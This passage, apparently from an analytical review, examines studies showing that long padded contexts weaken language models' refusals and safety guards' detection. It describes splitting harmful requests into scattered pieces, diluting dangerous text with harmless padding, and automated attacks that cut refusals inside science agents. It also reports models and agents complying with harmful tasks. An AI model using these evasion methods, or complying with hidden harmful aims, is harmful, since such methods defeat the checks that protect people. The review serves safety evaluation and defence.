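The averages don't show how widely the models differ. The following table gives the percentage of safe answers for eight of them. The figures for inferred aims are averages of the three split versions.

| Model | Explicit request, 64,000 tokens | Inferred aim, no padding | Inferred aim, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
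| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 8 | 22 |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| Average of all 15 models | 95 | 56 | 42 |

When models had to infer a request's aim, 12 of the 15 gave fewer safe answers at 64,000 tokens than without padding. GPT-4o-mini hardly changed, and two models became safer. Qwen3-next improved most on the version with a missing link, where its share of safe answers rose from 29 to 64 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose from 9 to 36 per cent on the same version, but most of its answers were still unsafe.

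OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, account for almost half of the average decline. The other 13 models fell less, from 50 to 42 per cent. Newer models were not always safer. OpenAI's commercial models improved a great deal between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, but at 64,000 tokens Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on both explicit requests and inferred aims.

Fu and colleagues conclude that longer contexts widen the gap between explicit and inferred aims. Measured in percentage points, they are right, since the gap grew from 44 to 53 points. When they resampled the 100 requests 10,000 times, the ranges for the two figures didn't overlap, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the increase.

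But percentage points can mislead when one of the rates starts close to 100. On the z scale from signal detection theory, the average decline for inferred aims, from 56 to 42 per cent, is about 0.35 units. If the true rate for explicit requests without padding was 99.9 per cent, a decline of 0.35 units would have lowered it only to 99.7 per cent. The actual rate at 64,000 tokens was 95 per cent, or 97 without Gemini 3 Flash. A long context may therefore weaken refusal of explicit requests at least as much, but the rate changes little because the models refuse them so firmly to begin with. Rates this close to 100 are too uncertain to show whether this is the case.

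### What the controls rule out

A failure to find or combine the pieces can't explain why safe answers became rarer. A model that fails in this way can't fulfil the harmful aim, so the scoring counts its answer as safe.

It might even explain why some models became safer. In long contexts, Qwen3-next may have refused more often, or it may have lost track of the request among the books more often. The published scores don't distinguish between the two.

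Fu and colleagues checked whether three other models, both gpt-oss models and Gemini 3 Flash, could still do the underlying work. They paired the harmful aims with harmless ones from the same field, split them in the same way and asked the same neutral question. All three models worked out the split harmless aims in 95 to 100 per cent of cases at every length. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b got all of the harmless aims with a missing link right, but only 40 per cent of its answers to the harmful ones were safe. The samples were probably small, perhaps 20 aims each, because all the reported accuracies are multiples of 5. Even so, a model with a true accuracy much below 85 per cent would be unlikely to get all 20 right.

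When the harmless request appeared word for word in the context, gpt-oss-20b handled it correctly 95 per cent of the time without padding but only 75 per cent at 64,000 tokens. Oddly, it did better when it had to assemble the aim from pieces. If it also overlooked some of the explicit harmful requests, its 99 per cent safety score at 64,000 tokens includes those oversights as well as refusals, because both counted as safe.

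The results for harmless aims show that these models could work out what a scattered text was about, but not that they recognised the harmful aims as harmful. They also don't show whether padding made the models worse at telling harmful aims from harmless ones or just less willing to refuse. The models hardly ever refused the harmless aims at any length, which makes a general change in willingness hard to detect. If a model became less willing to refuse, and its refusals of harmless aims fell from 5 per cent without padding to practically none at 64,000 tokens, a sample of 20 would be too small to reveal the change. Harmless aims that sound dangerous would make a better comparison, because models refuse some of those even in short contexts.

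The explicit version is a weaker control than it seems, because the split versions do more than hide the aim. They also supply statements of fact, which can contain part of what a harmful answer needs, while the explicit request leaves the model to supply the knowledge. This makes the task closer to summarising a text than to answering a dangerous question, so some models may refuse it less often. The effect of relevant documents in the test by Lu and colleagues also suggests this. Researchers could check by adding the explicit request to the split versions. If refusals returned to nearly 100 per cent, the supplied facts would not explain the drop in refusals.

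Some of the pieces hinted at danger even on their own. Fu and colleagues used a separate model to check the 300 split versions. It found no complete request in any single piece, and it classified the combined pieces as implying the original aim in 295 versions. In 161 versions, it found some hint of danger in at least one piece. A model that gave an unsafe answer to one of these 161 versions therefore failed to respond to a warning sign in a single piece as well as to the harm in the combined aim.

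gpt-oss-120b gave about as many safe answers whether Fu and colleagues placed the pieces near the start, in the earlier or later middle, or near the end of the context. This rules out the "lost in the middle" pattern as an explanation for that model, but they didn't run this test on the other models. The test also doesn't show whether total length or the share of dangerous text matters, because both stayed the same.

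For gpt-oss-120b, the spacing between the pieces mattered more. At lengths from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, an average of 86 per cent of its answers were safe when all the pieces were next to each other, and 68 per cent when they were spread over the whole context. The difference was 15 percentage points even at 1,000 tokens, where the most widely separated pieces are less than two pages apart. Putting the pieces in the same quarter of the context was no better than spreading them everywhere. For gpt-oss-20b, spacing made almost no difference.

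The distance between the pieces doesn't explain the whole effect of padding. When the pieces stayed next to each other and only the book text around them grew, gpt-oss-120b's safe answers fell from 92 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 79 per cent at 16,000, and gpt-oss-20b's fell from 79 to 70 per cent. This decline could come from the greater total length or from the smaller share of dangerous text, since both changed together.

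Repeat tests also found a decline in safe answers, but its size varied. Fu and colleagues ran all 520 requests in AdvBench on the two gpt-oss models and MiniMax-M2, another open model. Safe answers to requests whose aim the models had to infer fell from 81 to 47 per cent on average, while safe answers to explicit requests stayed at 97 per cent or higher. Results for gpt-oss-20b were similar when a different language model wrote the pieces. On 100 requests from another collection, HarmBench, gpt-oss-120b fell from 94 to 69 per cent, about half its decline on AdvBench.

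Safety also varied with the kind of harm. Averaged over all models and lengths, 62 per cent of answers were safe when the inferred aim was harassment or bullying, but only 33 per cent when it was cybercrime. The figures for weapons and drugs are based on four requests, so they are very weak evidence about the most serious dangers.

Most of these additional tests used the gpt-oss models, which had the largest declines of all 15, so they may overstate the effect in the other models. The newest models in the main test date from late 2025, and there seems to be no published replication on their successors. Results changed a lot between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, while the Gemini models improved little, so we can't safely assume that current models do better or worse.

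### How the model's own reasoning affects refusal

Some models let the user choose how much effort they put into the reasoning they write before an answer. Fu and colleagues varied this setting for gpt-oss-120b on the split versions. At 64,000 tokens, safe answers rose from 12 per cent at low effort to 40 per cent at medium and 63 per cent at high effort. Without padding, the figures were 72, 91 and 92 per cent. More effort therefore helped much more in the long context, although more than a third of the answers there remained unsafe. (The paper also gives an average of 27 per cent for low effort across all lengths. This doesn't fit the separate figures, since even a score of zero at 16,000 tokens would give an average of 28.)

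They also classified the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b wrote at 16,000 tokens. At low effort, 7 per cent of its answers were safe. In 73 per cent, it combined the pieces without recognising that the aim was harmful, and in another 20 per cent it complied but gave a warning. At high effort, these shares fell to 13 and 10 per cent, and 76 per cent of answers were safe. Most of the improvement came with the model recognising the harmful aim more often. However, the effort setting may also change other things, such as the style of the answers, and the written reasoning can't prove what caused a refusal.

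Rodionov and colleagues found that padding cuts short a model's final checks, which may explain why effort matters more in long contexts. A model has to work out an aim before it can judge whether the aim is harmful, so this judgement also comes late and padding could easily remove it. A higher effort setting might restore it. This is still a guess, because the two studies used different tasks. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same harmful aim with and without padding and counting how often its reasoning assesses harm.

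Several studies that Fu and colleagues cite seem to contradict the finding that reasoning helps. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that long reasoning about harmless matters weakens a model's refusal of an accompanying harmful request. *SafeChain* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that long reasoning can lead models to comply with harmful requests.

The result from Zhao and colleagues is compatible with the one on effort. Reasoning about a request may lead the model to recognise that it is dangerous, but reasoning about a harmless puzzle is a kind of padding, even if the model writes it itself. Both studies fit the view that refusal depends on whether the reasoning includes a check for harm, and that the length of the reasoning matters only if it affects how likely that check is.

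*SafeChain* is harder to reconcile, because there the long reasoning concerns the harmful request itself. The difference may lie in how obvious the harm is. A model can recognise an openly stated harmful request immediately, so further reasoning does little to help it recognise the harm but can produce a justification for complying. When the harmful aim is implied, the model has to reason to recognise it. More reasoning could therefore make the same model refuse explicit requests less often and implicit ones more often. The models also differ in how their developers trained them to reason about safety, which could explain the disagreement just as well.

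The published effort results don't show which of these explanations is right, because they cover only requests whose aim the model has to infer. Both gpt-oss models gave safe answers to nearly all explicit requests at medium effort, so testing those requests at higher effort would show little improvement. A better experiment would use explicit requests that a model refuses about half the time, and test them both whole and split into pieces at different effort levels.

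## Is it length itself, or the small share of dangerous text, that hides a hazard?

Fu and colleagues padded their inputs with book extracts, which made the inputs longer and the dangerous text a smaller share of them, so either change could explain the drop in safe answers. Training models on longer texts should help if length is the cause. But if the small share is the cause, a model could handle long inputs well and still miss one dangerous paragraph among hundreds of harmless ones. The most thorough attempt to separate the two causes used guard models and traced most of the loss to the harmless text around the dangerous text.

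### Harmless padding and repeated passages

Chen and colleagues drew about 15,200 short texts, some dangerous and some harmless, from 17 public safety benchmarks. They padded each one with Wikipedia text to a total of between 256 and 32,768 words, placing the short text at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. They had first discarded any Wikipedia extract that even one of a group of guard models labelled unsafe. In the comparison condition, they filled the same lengths with copies of a dangerous passage.

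The following table gives the average unsafe recall, which is the share of dangerous texts that a guard model labels unsafe.

| Condition | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous passage in Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Dangerous passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

The averages cover 13 guard models. Two have a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe here. Counting it as safe gives two more configurations, and average recall across all 15 in Wikipedia text fell from 73.1 to 23.0 per cent. Every configuration lost recall, but by very different amounts. Recall fell only from 83.7 to 68.9 per cent for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, but from 86.4 to 0.1 per cent for WildGuard. Each length had about 2,200 dangerous texts, so chance can't explain losses of this size.

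Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution causes most of the drop in recall and length causes the rest. Even at 256 words, recall was 9.4 points lower for passages placed in Wikipedia text than for repeated passages. Many passages are much shorter than that, so harmless text already made up a good part of the Wikipedia input.

### What repetition changes besides the share

The share of dangerous text is its amount divided by the total length, so no experiment can change just one of these three quantities. Harmless padding lowers the share without changing the amount, while repetition multiplies the amount and leaves the share as it was. In the longest inputs, a 100-word passage appears more than 300 times, which gives a guard model as many chances to detect it. These extra copies may offset some of the harm from length, in which case the harm is greater than the 17.9 points measured.

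Repetition also removes the effect of position, because a context full of copies always has a dangerous passage at both ends. In user requests padded to 16,384 words, the guards caught dangerous passages at the very start or end 30.9 percentage points more often than passages further in. But position can't explain the whole difference between padded and repeated texts. At 32,768 words, the advantage of the two ends was 17.1 points across all texts, which puts recall at the ends at roughly 35 per cent, far below the 67.5 per cent with repeated passages.

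Truncation could also make dilution look worse than it is. The longest inputs have about 44,000 tokens, and some guard models may not accept that many. WildGuard, for example, builds on Mistral-7B-v0.3, and *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) lists a context window of 32,000 tokens for the instruction-tuned version of that model. Truncation may remove the only dangerous passage from a padded input, whereas a text made of copies will still contain plenty of them. However, average recall in Wikipedia text had already fallen to 44.9 per cent at 4,096 words, or about 5,500 tokens, which would fit even in a window of 8,000. Most of the loss therefore occurred before truncation was likely.

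Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were hateful, offensive or toxic. At a fixed length, the models found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences as these rose from 5 to 50 per cent of the list, so length can't explain the difference. When the number of harmful sentences was fixed instead, adding harmless ones lowered the proportion of harmful sentences that the models found. A smaller proportion of the sentences they flagged were actually harmful, too, but this is weaker evidence, because more harmless sentences create more opportunities for false alarms even if the model judges each sentence as well as before.

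The two studies therefore agree that adding harmless text does more damage than adding the same amount of dangerous text. Their results can't show exactly how much of the effect comes from length and how much from share. In one sense no exact split exists, because at any fixed length a larger share means more dangerous text.

### Discernment and willingness to say "unsafe"

The guard models' recall on harmless texts, the share they correctly labelled safe, hardly changed on average. Chen and colleagues report a fall of 1.3 points, but the figures in their table average to a rise of 1.3. Recall fell by up to 32 points in the four configurations whose unreadable answers counted as false alarms, and rose by between 2.6 and 16.7 points in the other 11. The guards in those 11 raised fewer false alarms in long texts because they labelled both harmless and harmful ones "safe" more often.

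Signal detection theory can show whether a guard had also become worse at telling dangerous texts from harmless ones. The table below applies its two measures to Llama Guard 3, whose answers were all readable at the greatest length.

| Length | Dangerous texts labelled unsafe (H) | Harmless texts labelled unsafe (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 66.1% | 7.9% | 1.83 | 0.50 |
| 32,768 words | 14.5% | 1.8% | 1.05 | 1.58 |

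Discriminability (d′) fell by more than 40 per cent, and the criterion (c) moved a long way towards "safe". If the developer lowered the threshold for long texts until the guard again raised false alarms on 7.9 per cent of the harmless ones, the guard would catch about 36 per cent of the dangerous ones. That is up from 14.5 per cent, but still far below the 66.1 per cent it caught at 256 words.

Two other guards with no unreadable answers followed the same pattern. PolyGuard's d′ fell from 1.84 to 0.77, and Qwen3Guard-Gen's fell from 2.19 to 1.24 in its strict configuration. In both cases c rose by roughly one unit.

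Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results suggest why the threshold might move. When Llama-3 judged sentences from a hate speech collection one at a time, it called 71 per cent of them hateful, although only 38 per cent were. When it judged many sentences in one list, the proportion it flagged was close to the true one, though it often flagged the wrong sentences. Its threshold therefore seems to depend on the surrounding text, and thousands of harmless words could have a similar effect on a guard model. Adjusting the threshold in this way makes sense for estimating how common hate speech is, but a guard model has to report a single dangerous passage however much harmless text surrounds it.

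The repeated-passage condition has no harmless texts, so we can't calculate d′ or c for it. Recall may have stayed fairly high there partly because long, repetitive text makes guard models more likely to label it unsafe. Repeating harmless passages to the same lengths would be an easy way to check this.

### How softmax spreads attention

Attention is a possible mechanism for dilution, and it is simple enough to calculate. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which weigh the earlier text in parallel. A head scores every token for relevance, then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

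Suppose one relevant token scores s points above n other tokens, which all have the same score. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so we can set the score of the others to zero. Each of them then contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum, and the relevant token contributes eˢ. Its weight is

w = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

With a lead of 5, eˢ is about 148. That is more than 100 other tokens contribute together, but very little next to 32,000.

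| Other tokens (n) | Weight with s = 5 | Weight with s = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 32,000 | 0.5% | 99% |

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a more general version that doesn't require the other scores to be equal. If at least m other tokens score within Δ points of the relevant one, its weight can't exceed 1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ)). Dividing the top and bottom of the formula above by eˢ gives the same expression. They also show that the lead needed to guarantee a given weight grows with the logarithm of the context's length, so each doubling of the context adds about 0.7 points. In the example, a weight of 60 per cent requires a lead of about 5 points over 100 tokens and 10.8 points over 32,000.

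Similarly, *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) argues that the largest attention weight approaches zero as the input grows, which holds if the scores stay within a fixed range. But if a head scores the relevant token far enough above the others, there is little dilution, as the right-hand column of the table shows. A head that specialises in threats might score an article about canals so low that thousands of words of it would take little weight away from a threat.

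A model also has many attention heads, and one that finds the dangerous passage may be enough even if the others attend mostly to the surrounding text. The passage can also affect the final token indirectly. Earlier layers can combine the words of a threat into a representation of the whole sentence, and later tokens can carry that information forward. The formula describes one head in one layer, so it can't predict how a complete model will behave.

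Dilution can still cause a real model to fail. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find, among many documents in its context, the one that answers a question. The right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000, or about a million tokens. The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, but almost all of it now came from irrelevant documents.

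As the number of documents grew, some attention heads kept finding the right one for longer than the model as a whole did. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked it first for 33 per cent of questions, but the heads' combined scores did so for only 6 per cent. With 10,000 documents, even the individual heads mostly failed to find it. When Gollapudi and colleagues used Nakanishi's method, which multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, accuracy at 10,000 documents rose from 0.5 to 56.8 per cent on one set of questions. This is good evidence that dilution is a cause, although the task was finding documents and did not test safety.

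### Reasoning in a diluted context

A model that overlooks a passage at first might still find it by reasoning before it answers. Bansal and colleagues tested this with tasks that closely resemble the pump log. In one, a bank's transaction log of 25 to 500 entries contained a single error. In another, there was a single bug in up to 10,000 lines of code. Small Qwen3 models became much less accurate as the text grew. Reasoning helped in short contexts but made little difference in the longest ones.

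The proof suggests that writing more reasoning tokens doesn't help unless at least one of them gives the passage substantial attention weight. Each token depends on the same attention, so the passage can affect it only as much as that weight allows.

This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that more reasoning effort helped gpt-oss-120b more at 64,000 tokens than without padding. But that model could already find and combine the pieces at that length, so it mainly had to judge what they added up to, which reasoning can help with. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the models probably failed earlier, at finding the error. The difference in model size may also matter.

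### From attention to the label

Chen and colleagues measured how dilution affects attention in six guard models. They averaged attention over all heads and layers at the last token of the input, where the guard is about to produce its label. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words of mostly harmless text, attention to the dangerous passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. Evenly spread attention would have fallen much more, since the input grew 128 times longer. The guards' attention therefore offset most of the dilution, but not enough to keep their recall from falling.

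A guard's decision score is its score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", and a positive result leads to an "unsafe" label. As the harmless text grew, the average decision score fell in all six guards, and in several of them the scores for many dangerous texts dropped below zero.

When passages were repeated, the weight on dangerous text rose slightly as the input got longer, and the decision scores of most of the six guards stayed steady or rose. This is evidence against a large effect of length on these guards. Much of the 17.9-point loss in the repeated-passage condition probably came from the other seven models, some of which had trouble producing a readable answer.

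Attention, decision scores and recall could all fall with length without affecting one another. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after removing the effect of length, across 48 data points (six guards at eight lengths each). The correlation was 0.65 between attention and decision score, 0.83 between decision score and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The last figure is close to the product of the other two (0.54), as it would be if attention affected recall only through the decision score.

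This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The high correlation between decision score and recall is almost guaranteed, because the score determines the label. The 48 points also come from only six guards, which differ in many ways besides attention, including their training. Better training might make a guard both attend more to dangerous passages and judge them better, without one causing the other.

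Experiments that change what the guard can see are more convincing. In inputs of 8,192 words or more, Chen and colleagues hid everything except the dangerous passage and the guard's own instructions. The guards labelled 70.2 per cent of these inputs unsafe, compared with 47.8 per cent when they could see everything. (The main test's results imply that these guards caught only about 40 per cent of unsafe inputs at these lengths, so the two tests may have scored the answers differently.) When a guard missed a passage in a long text, it could therefore often recognise the same passage on its own. One of the two remedies that Chen and colleagues propose uses this by splitting long inputs into short pieces.

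They also ran a control in which the guards could see an equal amount of random harmless text but not the dangerous passage. The proportion labelled unsafe fell to 24.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the improvement came from keeping the dangerous evidence and not from shortening the input, but a drop was to be expected because no guard could detect a passage it couldn't see. The more useful finding is that the guards still labelled almost a quarter of inputs unsafe when they could see no dangerous text, so some of the correct labels in the other conditions may have been correct by chance.

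In a more targeted intervention, Chen and colleagues left the text unchanged and adjusted the 5 per cent of attention heads that most consistently favoured dangerous passages over padding. Multiplying these heads' attention to the dangerous passage by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in the selected heads therefore influences the label, but even an eightfold increase recovered much less recall than hiding the padding did. The intervention changed only what the last token took in, so it couldn't undo any effect the padding had already had on earlier steps.

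These heads are probably not specific to safety. Chen and colleagues compared each guard with the general-purpose model it was built from. When they ranked the heads by attention to the dangerous passage, the order was much the same in both models, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96. Safety training had mostly strengthened heads that already picked out relevant text. A guard that misses a threat among encyclopaedia articles might therefore miss a recipe just as easily if its task were to find recipes, but the study did not test this on a neutral task.

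### Does the kind of padding matter?

Chen and colleagues placed every passage both in randomly chosen Wikipedia text and in text on a similar topic. On average, the guards caught more of the dangerous passages in the related text, by 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on the length. The difference was largest at around 1,000 to 2,000 words, and only gpt-oss-safeguard-20b clearly went against the trend. This difference is small compared with the 50.9 points lost to length and dilution together.

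One suggested explanation is that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the subject of the danger, but it could also simply make the guard more likely to label any passage unsafe. We can't distinguish these explanations without knowing whether related text also led to more false alarms on harmless passages, and the published comparison covers only dangerous ones.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that relevant documents make unsafe answers more likely. A guard model doesn't have to answer the user, so the same related text could help the guard and still make the model it protects less safe.

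Recall falls with other kinds of padding as well as with encyclopaedia articles. Between 256 and 32,768 words, six guards lost 41.3 points when the padding came from real conversations with chatbots, 34.7 points with computer code and 33.0 points with Chinese Wikipedia. The drop was large in all three cases, but the differences between them are uncertain because this test was much smaller, with apparently only about 50 dangerous texts for each length and kind of padding.

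### Shifts in the model's internal states

A long input may also change how a model represents danger, even if dangerous text makes up much of it. For each token, a model computes a hidden state at every layer, a long list of numbers that carries information about the text so far. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) cites *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) for the finding that these states shift systematically as the input grows.

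Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on short and long prompts. This detector compares a model's hidden states at the last token of a prompt with those from 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, each at most 256 tokens long. He measured how often it gave a harmful prompt a higher risk score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With hidden states from Qwen3.5-4B, this rate fell from 0.777 for short prompts to 0.587 for prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. With those from Gemma-4-E4B, it fell from 0.706 to 0.521.

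Dilution probably doesn't explain most of this. A separate detector, which used a different model to compare the topics of texts, could tell harmful from harmless prompts about equally well from their first, middle or last 256 tokens. The signs of harm therefore seem to run throughout these long prompts.

Ronchetti then replaced the short examples with ones of more than 512 tokens, and the average for the two models on long prompts rose from 0.554 to 0.722. The hidden states had evidently kept much of the information about harm, but the detector had been comparing them with the wrong examples. The detector reached 0.828 when it also read the hidden states at every 256th token and averaged the two highest risk scores, which suggests that the last token alone doesn't capture all of that information.

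The evidence that length causes the shift is less clear. Ronchetti compared the states of harmless inputs, which were questions about reference passages, with those of the short harmless examples. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, similarity for Qwen3.5-4B was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones. If length were the only cause, the long inputs should have been the least similar. The inputs also came from several collections, so their subjects and style probably varied with length. Padding the same prompts to several lengths would separate these effects.

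The experiment tested a detector attached to two small models, so it doesn't show that the models themselves would have handled the long prompts less safely. But it does show that length alone can hide a hazard from a detector, because one set up on short texts can fail on long ones even when signs of harm appear throughout.

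## What does unrelated text do to agents that are asked to do harm?

Unrelated text could make an agent more dangerous by weakening its tendency to refuse, or less dangerous by weakening its ability to work.

Hadeliya and colleagues added unrelated text to the harmful tasks in AgentHarm and to their harmless versions. Refusals rose in one agent, fell in another and changed little in the other two. The two agents whose refusals changed most also lost much of their ability to complete tasks of either kind.

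### Padded tasks for four agents

The agents ran on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. Each agent received a task, simulated tools and between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, though one model received up to 800,000. GPT-5 received at most 150,000 because it couldn't handle 200,000. The padding came either before the task or between the task and the agent's first action.

Hadeliya and colleagues used four kinds of padding:

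- random tokens, which read as gibberish in several languages;
- fiction from one of five genres, such as humour or crime;
- Wikipedia articles and textbook extracts on subjects related to the task;
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them.

GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 per cent of harmful tasks without padding and about 40 per cent with the longest padding. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80 per cent at first and far fewer as the padding grew. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually refused between 10 and 20 per cent of tasks in each category of harm, and its refusal rate changed little until the text nearly filled its context window.

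Scores on the harmless tasks also fell, from 80 to 40 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano and to zero for Grok 4 Fast. The decline was already severe at 100,000 tokens, even though the models' context windows hold one million and two million tokens respectively.

### Refusals and completed harm

GPT-4.1-nano refused eight times as many harmful tasks, but that may not mean it became safer. An agent that receives 200,000 tokens of gibberish after its instructions may well reply that it can't help, and a judge could count that as a refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem on AgentHarm by sorting refusals by whether the model cites the harm, a lack of the necessary tools, both, or no reason. The study's judge could count all of them as refusals. If GPT-4.1-nano was merely confused, it should also have refused more of the harmless versions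 of the tasks.

A rough calculation shows how much each change could matter for GPT-4.1-nano. It assumes that harmful tasks are as difficult as their twins and that a refused task scores nothing. Without padding, the agent attempts 95 per cent of harmful tasks and scores 80 per cent on them, which gives a harm score of 76. The extra refusals alone would lower this to 48, and the loss of ability alone to 38. Together they lower it to 24. Most of the apparent gain in safety would therefore have occurred even if the agent had not refused more often.

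In Grok 4 Fast, the same calculation makes the drop in refusals look less alarming, because if the agent can no longer complete any task, its harm score is zero whatever its refusal rate. The drop still matters because a later model that refused just as rarely but could complete tasks at 200,000 tokens would do real harm.

A refused task can still score above zero, because AgentHarm gives partial credit for completed steps and some agents refused only after several steps. For example, an agent might search for information about a victim and then decline to send the threatening message. Hadeliya and colleagues found that these late refusals made up a larger share of all refusals in long contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. They suggest that long contexts make agents less able to detect a threat early. If so, a falling refusal rate reflects only part of the problem, because some of the remaining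 refusals come after the agent has already done something harmful.

Newer models can also refuse less often without completing more harmful requests, even without padding. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared language models on their own with the same models inside software for chemistry and drug research. When users asked directly, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0 per cent of harmful requests on its own but only 8.7 per cent inside an agent called DrugAgent. The rate of successful harmful answers was 2.7 per cent for the model alone and 1.3 per cent for the agent.

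The outcome was very different when an automated attack kept revising the requests. GPT-5.5's refusal rate dropped from 80 per cent to 6 per cent inside one chemistry agent and 8 per cent inside another, and harmful answers rose from 2 to 60 per cent in both. These figures come from one run of 50 requests, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. A drop in refusals can therefore be almost harmless or very dangerous, so completed harm has to be measured separately.

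*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents in longer interactions, uses a more informative scoring system that gives each run one of five labels: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal or indeterminate. In a test padded with unrelated text, "indeterminate" could be used for confused replies that would otherwise count as refusals.

### Inconsistencies and limits in the padded study

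The paper's abstract says that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80 to about 10 per cent at 200,000 tokens, but the main text says that it halved, which would leave it at about 40 per cent. The two figures may come from different kinds or positions of padding. Both show a large fall, but its size is uncertain.

The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 have a more serious problem. The paper lists the model's context window as 128,000 tokens but reports results at 200,000, although it says that padding never went beyond a model's window. Differences in how models divide text into tokens are unlikely to explain this, because DeepSeek would have to use at least 36 per cent fewer tokens for the same text. If software cut the text to fit, the effect would depend on which part it removed. With the padding last, cutting the end would leave the task intact, but cutting the beginning would delete it.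 Truncation may therefore explain the change in DeepSeek's behaviour near its limit, and the results above 128,000 tokens are best ignored.

The agents' refusal rates without padding also limit what we can learn from the study. GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek already refused so few harmful tasks that their rates could hardly fall. Only GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast could have shown a large drop, and just one of them did, so we can't tell from this study which result is typical.

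The agents' refusal rates are not fully comparable. GPT-4.1-nano judged which replies were refusals for three of the agents, including itself. It tended to miss GPT-5's refusals, because GPT-5 often offered a harmless alternative instead of declining outright. Hadeliya and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to judge GPT-5's replies and told it to count such alternatives as refusals. This correction is sensible, but it means that GPT-5's high refusal rate is based on a broader definition of refusal.

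All the tasks came from the easiest version of AgentHarm, which gives detailed instructions and hints about which tools to use. This keeps planning difficulties from obscuring the effect of padding, but agents that have to plan for themselves may become less capable at shorter context lengths. The study did not test any Claude models. Companies that provide access to the models may also apply their own safety filters, so some of the changes in refusals may not come from the models.

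Hadeliya and colleagues also broke down the results by eight categories of harm. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, began to refuse fraud tasks more often at about 50,000 tokens, earlier than in other categories. AgentHarm averages fewer than 14 base tasks per category, so such differences are weak evidence.

### The kind and position of the added text

Hadeliya and colleagues found that the agents' scores and refusals depended on the kind of padding and its position as well as its length. The four kinds differ in more than relevance. One kind consisted of descriptions of other tasks, some of them harmful, so an agent that refused a harmless task with this padding may have been responding to the harmful requests in its context.

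*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) used a closer comparison. Agents read a policy file with eight formatting rules, then investigated a fault in a web application. Five rules banned something, such as bullet points, and three required something, such as an incident number. Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools that the agents didn't need. A control condition instead used descriptions of 20 monitoring tools, which had the same structure but were less related to cloud operations.

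A run counted as a failure only if the agent's final report met all three requirements but broke at least one ban. This usefully excludes agents that had forgotten the whole policy file. With the cloud tools, the failure rate was 12.7 percentage points higher in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 points higher in Llama 3.3 70B than with no added tools. Gamage attributes 62 to 100 per cent of these increases to the meaning of the added text, because the monitoring tools had much less effect.

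The monitoring descriptions were longer, at about 12,400 tokens in total compared with 9,600, so length can't explain why they did less damage. But each condition had only about 180 runs per model, so chance could produce a gap of 7 points. Gamage also chose formatting rules because safety training doesn't reinforce them, so models may abandon a ban on bullet points more easily than a refusal to help with a serious crime.

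Robots provide a simpler example of how the kind of text can matter. In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (2026), Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues added irrelevant words to commands for five models that control robots. The models turn camera images and a written command into movements, which the researchers tested in simulated rooms. Some of the added phrases were random remarks, such as comments about somebody's mood. Others gave the location of an object unrelated to the command. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed.

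| Model and type of task | Command alone | Short random remark | Short phrase about an object's location | Longer random remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLARP, moving objects around a home | 98.3 | 90.8 | 46.2 | 60.7 |
| OpenVLA, same objects with different goals | 77.5 | 43.5 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
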